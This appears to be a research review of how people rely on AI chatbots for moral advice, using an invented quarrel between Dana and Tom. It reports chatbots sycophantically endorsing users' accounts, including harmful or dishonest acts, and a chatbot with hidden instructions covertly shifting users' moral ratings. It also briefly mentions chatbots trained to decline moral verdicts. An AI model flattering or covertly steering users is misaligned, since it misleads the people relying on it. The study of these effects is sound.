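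On seven-point scales, participants rated the quality of the reply 0.64 points lower, and the moral integrity of its source 1.09 points lower, when they thought the reply came from an AI. But labeling the reply as AI-generated had no detectable effect on how much it changed their view of the conflict.

Warnings about an advisor may not help much either. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported in 2022 that people relied on an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning reasons to distrust it. Landes and colleagues later found much the same with a chatbot that had just given participants absurd advice. The main sign that a label can weaken moral advice is still Krügel's bridge case, in which advice had a somewhat smaller effect when it was attributed to ChatGPT than to a moral advisor.

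### The user's own account

Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually supplies all the evidence and may leave out facts that count against her. A one-sided account can therefore go beyond framing in the strict sense, because it can change which facts the advisor has as well as how they are described. A good human advisor might ask what the other person would say, but a chatbot may endorse the account without asking.

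Cheng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three kinds of prompt: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 forum posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. For each model they calculated

endorsement rate = replies that approve of the user's action / replies that approve or disapprove of it.

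The researchers report that, overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the general requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On the forum posts, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases, while the forum did so in none. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts, for which there was no human comparison.

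The approval rate for the general requests is less dramatic than it appears because it leaves out replies that took no clear position. The typical model gave a clear yes or no to only 885 of the 3,027 requests, and it approved in most of those cases. For the forum posts, the human figure is zero by design because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster. Any judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above zero. Still, siding with the poster in half of these cases is far more than occasional disagreement, and the result held up when the researchers used other human judges for comparison.

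The models date from the period of GPT-4o, and newer ones may endorse users more or less often. The results agree with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that models are more lenient towards narrators when they can answer freely. But in that study, adding a blatant self-justification to the stories made the models slightly more likely overall to blame the narrator. In one story, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three of the four blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Narrators may be more likely to avoid blame by telling a story that makes them look reasonable than by claiming to be innocent.

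Mentioning other people's opinions can also sway a model. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), Kim and Flanigan told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any reasons. On moral questions, strong versions of these claims changed about 37% of answers on average, whether they pointed towards the answer in the test's key or away from it. The researchers conclude that the models couldn't distinguish good pressure from bad. But the models had matched the key only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, no better than chance. If their answers were unrelated to the key, pressure in either direction would have the same effect. The study does show that these claims can change moral verdicts, though much more easily in some models than in others. Pressure away from the key changed about 13% of GPT-4o's answers and 68% of those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

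Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how endorsement affects people. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to either support or criticise them. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

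| Experiment | Felt more in the right after support than after criticism | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Own conflict, live chat (800) | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

The effects were still clear when people discussed their own conflicts, but smaller, perhaps because these people already had firm views. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no detectable difference to the effects. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after support.

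The figures can't show how much sycophancy itself changed people, because no group received neutral advice or went without advice. Supportive replies may have made people surer of themselves, critical replies may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The results are best read as the effect of getting one kind of advice rather than the other. They show that users were open to criticism when they got it, which makes it more important that chatbots often don't offer any.

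Users have little reason to seek out criticism, though. Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the two experiments with a reported figure, were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and the researchers warn that this may encourage sycophancy. Maier likewise doubts that such ratings would reveal the biases towards "no" and inaction. A user would have to ask the same question again in different words to notice that the answers are inconsistent.

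### One conflict told from both sides

Suppose Tom finds out who reported him. He and Dana stop speaking, and each describes the quarrel to the same chatbot. Dana explains that Tom had been taking the company's money and that she was afraid he would talk her out of reporting it. Tom explains that he had already arranged to repay the money and that a close friend reported him without warning. Both accounts are true, but each leaves out what matters most to the other. The chatbot tells Dana she was right to act without speaking to Tom first, but it tells Tom that Dana should have spoken to him.

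Before asking the chatbot, each was 60% sure of being in the right. If the chatbot were impartial and right nine times in ten, it would be nine times as likely to support someone in the right as someone in the wrong. Its support should then raise the odds of being in the right from 60:40 to 540:40, or about 93%.

But a chatbot given only one side isn't impartial. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues in which models were given opposing accounts of forum conflicts and supported both sides in nearly half of them. Even if the chatbot always supported whoever was right in the other half, a person in the right would always get support and a person in the wrong would get it about half the time. Support should therefore only double the odds that the person is right, from 60:40 to 120:40, or a 75% chance.

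| | Dana: "I was right not to speak to Tom first" | Tom: "Dana should have spoken to me first" |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking the chatbot | 60% | 60% |
| After support, treating it as impartial | 93% | 93% |
| After support, allowing for sycophancy | 75% | 75% |
| After learning that the other got support too | 60% | 60% |

The last row follows because a chatbot that supports both sides in a quarrel gives no information about who is right. Unless Tom's account contains new facts, Dana should go back to where she started. If she stays at 93%, she is treating her own description of the quarrel as independent advice. She and Tom can't both be right, so the chatbot has also moved at least one of them away from the truth. An observer can know this without deciding which one.

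This chain from account to verdict to final judgement is an inference, because no published study appears to have tested the whole of it. The earlier work on opposing accounts supports the first step, and the experiments on supportive and critical replies support the second. But in those experiments, the researchers decided in advance whether the chatbot would support the user, even when people described their own conflicts. An ordinary chatbot might give many users a mixed answer, and people might discount its support if they realised that their story was one-sided.

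Some evidence suggests that they don't realise this. Participants often called the supportive chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, support also had a larger effect on people who saw the advisor as more objective. Those people may have trusted it because it seemed neutral, or they may have called it objective because it agreed with them. If an AI's reputation for neutrality does add to its influence, labelling advice as AI could make users more convinced by their own side of the story when the advisor repeats it to them.

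To test how one-sided accounts affect both the advice and people's reliance on it, researchers could recruit pairs of people who had really quarrelled, such as flatmates, and ask each person privately how sure they were of being in the right. Each would then describe the quarrel to an ordinary chatbot and answer the question again. In a second set of pairs, the chatbot would read both accounts before advising either person. If both members of a pair became surer of being in the right more often in the first set than in the second, the one-sided accounts would be the likely cause. The researchers could then show each person in the first set what the chatbot had told the other member of their pair. Anyone who remained just as sure, without learning new facts that favoured their side, would be giving the chatbot's support more weight than it deserved.

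## Does reflection make people rely less on AI moral advice?

Reflection, the deliberate checking of a first answer, could weaken an AI's influence or strengthen it. Dana asked the chatbot about Tom in the evening and filed her report the next morning. If she had spent the night thinking it over, she might have given the chatbot's answer less weight after noticing that it had heard only her side. She might also have found more reasons to agree with it.

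### Measuring and inducing reflection

Psychologists often measure reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. One question from a later version, the CRT-2, asks what place you are in if you are running a race and overtake the person in second place. When the CRT-2 was new, more than a third of the people who took it said "first". The correct answer is second, because the leader is still ahead.

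A high score on a test of reflection suggests that someone tends to check their first answers. This tendency is different from reflection that an experimenter induces on a particular occasion. If reflective people follow AI advice less often, it may be because they are more intelligent or know more, so telling others to think harder might not have the same effect. To measure the effect of reflection itself, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to reflect or not, using a method that actually makes them reflect.

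Some popular methods of prompting reflection don't seem to increase it. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, compared several methods in an online experiment with 1,748 UK residents, who each answered four questions from the CRT-2, a test of cognitive reflection. Asking people to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer made no detectable difference to their scores, and neither did having them write about a time when careful reasoning had worked out well.

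Asking people to explain each answer in at least one sentence raised their test scores (d = 0.47, compared with people who just took the test). So did a short training exercise with three trick questions and an explanation of the mistake behind each (d = 0.52). One question was how many of each animal Moses took on the ark (none, because it was Noah's ark). Combining the two methods worked no better than either alone.

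The two methods that failed might work if people followed the instructions. Among people told to wait 20 seconds, 45% answered at least one question early, and 21% of those assigned to write about a memory dropped out. Careful reading improves scores on the CRT-2, so a method that raises those scores may not help people think about loyalty to a friend.

### Does reflection favour one kind of verdict?

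The psychologist Joshua Greene theorized that duty-based moral judgements come mostly from automatic emotional reactions, and consequence-based ones mostly from deliberate reasoning. If so, reflection should make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Early experiments supported this, with people giving fewer consequence-based answers under time pressure and more after a task meant to make them reflective.

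Gouiran and Cova (2024) report in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* that both results have been hard to replicate. They suggest that the methods may not have changed how much people reflected, which would fit the failures that Isler and colleagues found.

The link with people's general tendency to reflect is more reliable. Reflective people are more likely to approve of the sacrifice, but Gouiran and Cova point out that this depends on the question. Royzman and colleagues had earlier found that people with higher CRT scores were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (r = 0.17 and 0.29 in two studies). They were no more likely to call it required (r = −0.03 and −0.13), which is the answer someone who judged only by consequences would give. Gouiran and Cova propose that reflective people are more lenient about moral violations in general. In two studies, with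 455 and 428 participants, reflective people did judge minor wrongs more leniently, and this leniency statistically accounted for the link between reflection and approving of the sacrifice.

Reflection can also make people pay more attention to moral rules. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski with 917 people in total. In all three, participants who had to think about the reasons for their answers were more sensitive to moral norms than participants who had to rely on intuition, but they were more sensitive to consequences in only one.

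To find out whether reflection reduces reliance on AI moral advice, researchers have to check whether the advice influences people less when they reflect. They can't tell from a person's verdict whether that person reflected. Someone who goes from thinking about loyalty to thinking about who loses money may have reflected or may just have followed the chatbot.

### Puzzles with a faulty AI

The most detailed evidence comes from reasoning puzzles. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) asked people seven questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Including a small online replication, 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers. Most participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

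The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Correct AI answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 14 (the paper's summary gives 15).

These averages include many questions on which people never opened the chat. They consulted the AI on 54.4% of the questions where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. If it made no difference on the other questions, its effect where people did consult it was

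25.2 / 0.544 ≈ 46 points when it was right,

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They emphasise that people who consulted a faulty AI gave its answer 80% of the time. This overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and many would have made the same mistake alone. The 27-point loss is a better measure of the harm. Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

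Compared with the average participant, the odds of following a faulty answer were about 3.5 times as high for someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, and about a quarter as high for someone who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test. Across all the experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were also more likely to reject a faulty answer and solve the puzzle themselves. These correlations don't show that reflection protected anyone, because people who are good at puzzles are more likely to know the right answer and so have better reason to reject a wrong one.

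In the second experiment, 485 people answered the questions with either no time limit or 30 seconds per question. Among people answering without the AI, the limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. But people who consulted a faulty AI followed it about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). When they rejected its answer, they were less likely to find the right one with the limit.

The third experiment tested whether people could do better if they had a reason to be careful. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right.

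| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected faulty advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave attribute the rise in rejections of the AI's advice to more deliberate thinking. But the feedback also showed people that the AI was often wrong, which is a good reason to trust it less, however much they reflected. Their experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of pay, because everyone who got one also got the other. In Marcoccia's experiments, pay alone made people only somewhat more careful.

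The table also shows no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from a faulty AI, although people who had them did much better overall. The faulty AI lowered accuracy by 12 points without pay and feedback (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and by 19 points with them (from 64.2% to 45.5%). The difference between 12 and 19 could easily be chance, since each person answered only one question without the AI.

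All of these questions were reasoning puzzles, and Shaw and Nave list moral judgement among the subjects for future research. A person who thinks again about the race puzzle can see that "first" is wrong. But Dana could think for a long time about the advice "you should report him" without finding that kind of mistake, even if the advice was bad.

### Moral decisions in a hurry

Military researchers have tested how time pressure affects decisions with moral consequences. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers played drone operators who had to decide whether to bomb a position, with or without an AI's recommendation. Some recommendations were obviously wrong, so the researchers could identify over-reliance without settling a disputed moral question.

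Participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when the AI helped them, but time pressure didn't increase this effect. Time pressure alone didn't significantly change their moral decisions. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but seemed to take back some responsibility when it made a mistake.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the time limits as 15 and 4 seconds. The researchers had expected people to rely more on the AI when they had only 4 seconds. But 15 seconds is also a short time to consider enemies, allies, civilians and buildings. If neither limit left much time for reflection, comparing them can't show how reflection would have affected reliance. An obviously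 wrong recommendation may also be as easy to spot in 4 seconds as in 15.

The result agrees with the puzzle experiment, in which people in a hurry followed faulty advice about as often as everyone else. Neither experiment shows that giving Dana more time would have made her less likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

### A chatbot that asks questions

A chatbot could also prompt reflection by asking questions instead of giving a verdict. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of this by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research and consulting company, which analysed answers from 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but its chatbot was told to ask questions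 that would help people think rather than give answers.

The trial included both trolley cases. Without AI, approval of switching the train to the side track was about 71 percentage points higher than approval of pushing the man. With the questioning chatbot, the gap was about 56 points, almost entirely because approval of pushing rose from roughly 14% to 27%. For people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 67 points, not reliably different from the gap without AI.

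BIT suggests that the questions made people notice the similarities between the switch and push cases and judge them more consistently. But its analysis seems to use one answer per person, comparing people who saw the switch case first with people who saw the push case first. If these were their first answers, they couldn't have been comparing the cases, because they had only seen one. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily an improvement, because on many duty-based views there is a reason to judge the cases differently.

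The questions may have steered people instead. One of the sample questions in the chatbot's instructions was "What would a successful outcome look like?" In the bridge case, this question draws attention to the five people who would survive. Questions about what people are allowed to do to each other might have made pushing seem worse.

Dropout may also have affected the result. In the group without AI, 94% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with 65% in the group with the questioning chatbot. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this could greatly reduce or even reverse the trolley result. The trial also doesn't show that people relied less on the AI's moral advice, because the questioning chatbot gave no verdict for them to rely on.

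The rest of the trial shows what people can lose when a chatbot only asks questions. In one problem, participants imagined being a taxi driver who had taken the route that makes fewer drivers late. Without AI, people were 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the passenger had missed a flight than if the trip had gone well. For those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the difference was 10 points, but with the questioning chatbot it was still about 25. The ordinary chatbot also reduced two other biases, including anchoring on a random number, while the questioning chatbot didn't reliably reduce any. (Direct answers weren't always better. In a choice between magazine subscriptions, they made people more susceptible to a marketing trick.)

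A chatbot can also use questions to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings by arguing through questions, and four others with a neutral chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 9, the ratings that the first chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

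Some of that movement may have happened without any persuasion. The chatbot tried to lower every rating above 5 and raise every rating below 5, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, because they covered acts with both high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this explanation with further analyses. Pushing people with the same first rating in opposite directions would have been a stronger test.

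Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. The researchers infer that people were unaware of the influence, although they didn't ask participants about it directly. Earlier experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when advice has changed their judgement, so they may be even less likely to notice when a question has changed it.

Research on chatbots that ask questions doesn't always measure reliance. *Thinking Assistants* (2023), for example, compares them with chatbots that give advice and with a blank page to write on. It measures how deeply people reflect, but someone can reflect deeply and still do whatever the chatbot suggests.

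### Other ways to prompt reflection

A chatbot could ask for the user's own view before giving advice. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw recommends that people who want to protect their critical thinking form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. He bases this advice on his experiments, but they didn't test it. Wolff's participants, who chose before they saw any advice, rarely reversed their choice. But that experiment differed from those with larger effects in too many ways to show that choosing first was the reason.

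If a chatbot asks a person for her view before advising her, she may then defend that view against good advice. A sycophantic chatbot may also agree with whatever she says. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. People could avoid sycophantic agreement by writing down their view without showing it to the chatbot. An experimenter could test this by having some people tell the chatbot their view, others write it down privately and others go straight to the advice.

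An earlier paper, *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (2022), proposed that AI systems answer ethical questions from several perspectives to challenge the user's thinking. It said users should still judge for themselves whether an answer was true and morally acceptable. The paper presented the approach as a direction for research, not as a tested way to reduce reliance.

The closest evidence comes from a study by Tamura and colleagues, in which counterarguments led about a third of participants to change sides. But the counterarguments may have only replaced one influence with another, as may have happened with Tossell's cadets.

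A researcher can't calculate an advice effect if everyone reads both sides, because nobody gets advice for only one verdict. She could randomise the order of the arguments instead. If 55% of people think Dana should report Tom when the case for reporting comes last, and 45% do when it comes first (invented figures), the order has changed the verdicts of at least 10% of people, which is an error on any moral view.

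How much harm arguing both sides does depends on the question. Dana might learn something from the case for loyalty. But Sam, who hesitates to save a drowning child because of his new suit, shouldn't be given arguments for both choices. A chatbot that argued both sides of every question would make some bad options look more reasonable than they are.

Krügel and colleagues note that well-meaning developers can also train chatbots to decline to give a verdict. This prevents people from deferring to the chatbot's verdict, but it also deprives them of good advice. Someone who gets no answer may think it through, ask a friend, or try another chatbot. None of the moral advice experiments tracked what people did after a refusal. A chatbot would also fail to decline if it didn't recognise the dilemma, which might happen with Dana's.

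AI companies have addressed some of these choices in published guidelines. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to describe the significant views fairly on topics with several perspectives, and not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on it. Both documents come closer to presenting several sides than to refusing moral questions. They describe intended behaviour, so researchers still have to test how the models answer and whether those answers make users less reliant.

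### Does reflection only justify the AI's verdict?

All these methods rely on people questioning the advice when they reflect, but if Dana has already accepted the chatbot's verdict, she may use her reflection to defend it. Krügel and colleagues suspected something similar when people who had followed ChatGPT's advice rated its argument highly.

Venerina and colleagues suggest that their participants incorporated the AI's arguments into their own reasoning. Many of those who heard explanations described the AI as intellectually superior, free of emotional bias and able to draw on humanity's ethical norms. Someone who sees an AI this way may reflect by going over its reasons again. They would feel that they had thought the matter through, and might be more confident in the verdict than if they had accepted it without thinking.

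Asking people to justify their answers could make this worse, even though it was one of the methods that worked on the CRT-2. Isler and colleagues mention earlier findings that justification can harm decisions, especially when people are motivated to reach a particular conclusion. Nobody has a reason to prefer the answer "first" to the race question, but Dana may want to believe that she was right to report Tom, and the chatbot has already given her a justification.

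Using someone else's reasons isn't a fault in itself, but the objection is stronger if people would have defended the opposite verdict just as readily after the opposite advice. A researcher could test this by randomly giving people advice for or against reporting Tom, and having them write down their own reasons before the advice, after it or not at all. The results might look like this (invented figures):

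| When people write their reasons | Advice effect | Average confidence in the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 points | 60 out of 100 |
| Before the advice | 18 points | 65 out of 100 |
| After the advice | 30 points | 75 out of 100 |

In this example, reflecting before the advice makes people rely on it less. Reflecting afterwards does not change the advice effect but makes people more confident, as the objection predicts. If the effect had fallen to 18 points in the last row too, reflection would have helped people resist the advice even after they had read it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two advice effects, the researcher would need about 550 people in each of the six groups, or 3,300 in total.

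The researcher could also count how many of the reasons people write down after the advice were already in the chatbot's answer, and how many they thought of themselves. Dana might write that the money belongs to other people and that keeping quiet would make her part of the deception, both of which the chatbot had told her. If she also wrote that Tom might have an explanation, that would be her own reason, because the chatbot didn't mention it.

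## Do people defer to AI less on moral questions than on factual ones?

Much of the evidence on confident answers and reflection comes from film trivia, medical questions and puzzles. It applies to Dana's question about Tom only if people treat an AI's moral advice much as they treat its factual answers. Many people say they wouldn't, but it is less clear whether their behavior matches.

### What people say

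The best-known evidence comes from Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. American and Canadian participants read about either a machine or a person making decisions with lives at stake, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that machine or person to decide. Each study in the table had about 210 to 240 participants.

| Decision | Machine | Person | d |
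|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

These differences are large, and they persisted even when the outcome was good. Participants thought machines were less able to think than people and almost unable to feel, and both beliefs statistically explained part of the aversion in most of the studies. However, giving the surgical computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions didn't make its decision reliably more acceptable (2.43, against 2.29 for a flat voice).

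A higher success rate made people more willing to let a computer decide, but only when they could compare it with a doctor. When the computer and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide about the surgery. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. In another version of the study, each participant rated only the computer or only the doctor, and the success rate had no detectable effect on the ratings.

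Bigman and Gray's participants judged machines that make decisions, whereas Dana's chatbot only advised her. In the one study that offered an advisory role, most people accepted a machine's advice on a life-and-death choice. Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide about the surgery after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide. The studies also didn't compare moral decisions with non-moral ones, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people may be averse to machine decisions in many other areas.

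In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) compared different kinds of task in six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, they advertised financial and dating advice from either a person or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the advert for a person's advice and 1.6% on the advert for an algorithm's. For dating advice, which people see as more subjective, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

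Money and romance differ in many ways, so another of their experiments is more informative. Participants used an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm, on the researchers' measure, was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. The gap almost disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) when participants had also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions. People may rely on AI less for moral questions if they think of them as subjective, but Castelo and colleagues didn't test any.

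In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 286 American respondents rate how willing they were to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 2.38, about half a standard deviation below the midpoint ("somewhat"), so respondents were generally reluctant but not completely unwilling. Few of them had used chatbots much, and the researchers did not ask how willing they were to consult one about facts.

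People seem more comfortable with an AI that applies moral rules than with one that makes them. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, told 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. In one version, the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to check that it followed them. In the other, it needed someone to decide what the standards should be. Participants used a slider from 0 (a person) to 100 (an AI) to show which would produce more ethical results. The average was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding (d = 0.34).

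So people clearly preferred a person to make decisions, but were about evenly split on whether a person or an AI should do the checking. Nyilasy and colleagues make a stronger claim, that people prefer AI for checking. In one of their earlier experiments, people were slightly more willing to buy shoes from a company whose compliance checker was an AI (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7, d = 0.26). But that scenario mentioned financial incentives to cheat and made the human checker one of the company's executives, which gave participants a good reason to doubt him. In the direct comparison, which dropped the executive, participants showed no overall preference for the AI.

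Dana faced both a factual question and a moral one that evening. She might happily let a chatbot settle whether Tom's claims broke the expenses policy, since that is a matter of applying a rule. But whether she should report a friend is the kind of question people say they would rather leave to a person.

### What people do with the advice

People's stated reluctance is a poor guide to how they respond to an AI's moral reasoning. Aharoni's respondents compared ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by GPT-4 and one by a university student, before learning that an AI was involved. The students' answers were the best from a class of 68, yet respondents rated GPT-4's higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness and trustworthiness. They also agreed with GPT-4 more often, by about two pairs in ten.

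Lower trust in AI also doesn't necessarily mean less influence when people know the source of the advice. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants, and the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. But Landes and colleagues found no detectable difference in how much the two kinds of advisor changed people's judgements.

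None of this shows whether people follow AI advice less on moral questions than on factual ones, and comparing a figure from each literature can mislead. For example, Krügel's advice effect in the bridge case was 38 points, while people who consulted Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot gave its wrong answer to puzzles 80% of the time. Unlike the 38-point effect, the 80% includes people who would have given the same answer without the advice.

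Even comparisons between studies that use the same measure give mixed results. In Mizrak's population quiz, about 25% of people switched their answer when a neutral AI disagreed with them. That is more than the 13% who switched in Wolff's moral dilemmas but less than the figure of about a third in Tamura's. The moral studies differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the quiz.

Rates of deference on moral and factual questions are hard to compare, partly because the questions differ in difficulty. Researchers who study factual advice often pick obscure questions so that participants will need help, while those who study moral advice often pick famous dilemmas on which many people already have a view. Suppose everyone thinks an AI is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, and switches to its answer only when less than 70% sure of their own. If 60% of those who disagree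 with the AI about a fact are that unsure, but only 30% of those who disagree with it about a moral question are, the switching rates will be 60% and 30%, even though people treat the AI the same way in both cases. Researchers also can't match the quality of moral and factual advice, because moral questions have no agreed answer key.

Some experiments compare different kinds of question within one design. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) describes two studies by one team. In the first, participants estimating the number of dots in a picture moved towards an AI's estimate more often than towards a person's. In the second, which used a more subjective task, the person had more influence. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), Antoniou had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions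 and found no general preference for human answers.

Neither of these compared moral questions with factual ones. Aharoni and colleagues came closer by including both moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and acts that only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, in equal numbers. People preferred GPT-4's explanations more strongly for the moral wrongs. We would expect the opposite if people especially distrusted AI on morality, but these participants didn't yet know that an AI had written any of the explanations. BIT's trial used the same chatbot for trolley cases and other decision problems, but it measured biases in people's choices, not how often they followed the chatbot's answer.

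No published experiment seems to compare how much people rely on the same AI advisor for moral questions and for factual ones.

### Reasons to expect a difference

Moral conviction is one reason to expect people to defer to AI less on moral questions than on factual ones. Psychologists use the term for the feeling that a view is a matter of basic right and wrong. This differs from certainty, since someone can be certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia without caring much about it. In 2012, the psychologists Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka reported that people who opposed torture with strong moral conviction were less likely to give way to a group that supported it. If an AI's verdict influences people as a majority's opinion does, people with strong moral convictions should resist it too.

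But many moral questions don't involve anyone's deepest convictions. Dana asked because her concern for honesty conflicted with her concern for Tom. People with firm views on a question have less reason to ask a chatbot about it, so conviction may reduce deference mostly on questions they would never have asked.

Another possible reason is that people doubt there is anything for a moral advisor to know. In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave people factual claims, moral claims, and claims about convention and taste. They asked whether each had a correct answer, and whether someone who disagreed must be mistaken. On average, people treated moral claims as nearly as objective as factual ones and far more objective than matters of taste, but answers varied between individuals and issues. People were more likely to say there was a correct answer about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday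 than about abortion.

The implications of this for deference are unclear. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether Dana should report Tom has no reason to think a chatbot could know it, and Castelo's stock-index experiment suggests that people rely on algorithms less when a task seems subjective. But someone who thinks there is a fact may be confident of already knowing it and regard an AI that disagrees as wrong. Researchers could test this by adapting Castelo's method, telling some participants that careful reasoning can find the right answer to a moral question and others that the answer depends on personal values, then giving both groups the same advice.

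People may also choose advisors differently when a question is about values. To learn the population of Chile, Dana only needs someone who knows it. For advice about a friend, she might prefer someone who values friendship as much as she does, because that person's verdict is a better guide to what she would conclude after more thought. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which shared values increased trust between people and perceived similarity affected how they took advice. A machine may seem too different to help because it has never had a friend. But a sycophantic chatbot can seem very similar to its user, and might gain influence on value questions that it wouldn't have on factual ones.

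### A matched comparison

To find out whether people defer less on moral questions, researchers would first need to pair moral and factual questions that people answer with similar certainty before getting any advice. They could ask several hundred people many yes-or-no questions of both kinds and record each answer along with how sure the person was. Suppose 60% say that Dana should report Tom, with an average certainty of 65 out of 100. The researchers would pair that question with a factual one on which 60% say yes with the same average certainty, such as whether one country has more people than another. They should also match the spread of certainty, since an average of 65 could come from people who are all mildly confident or from a mix of people who are certain and people who are guessing.

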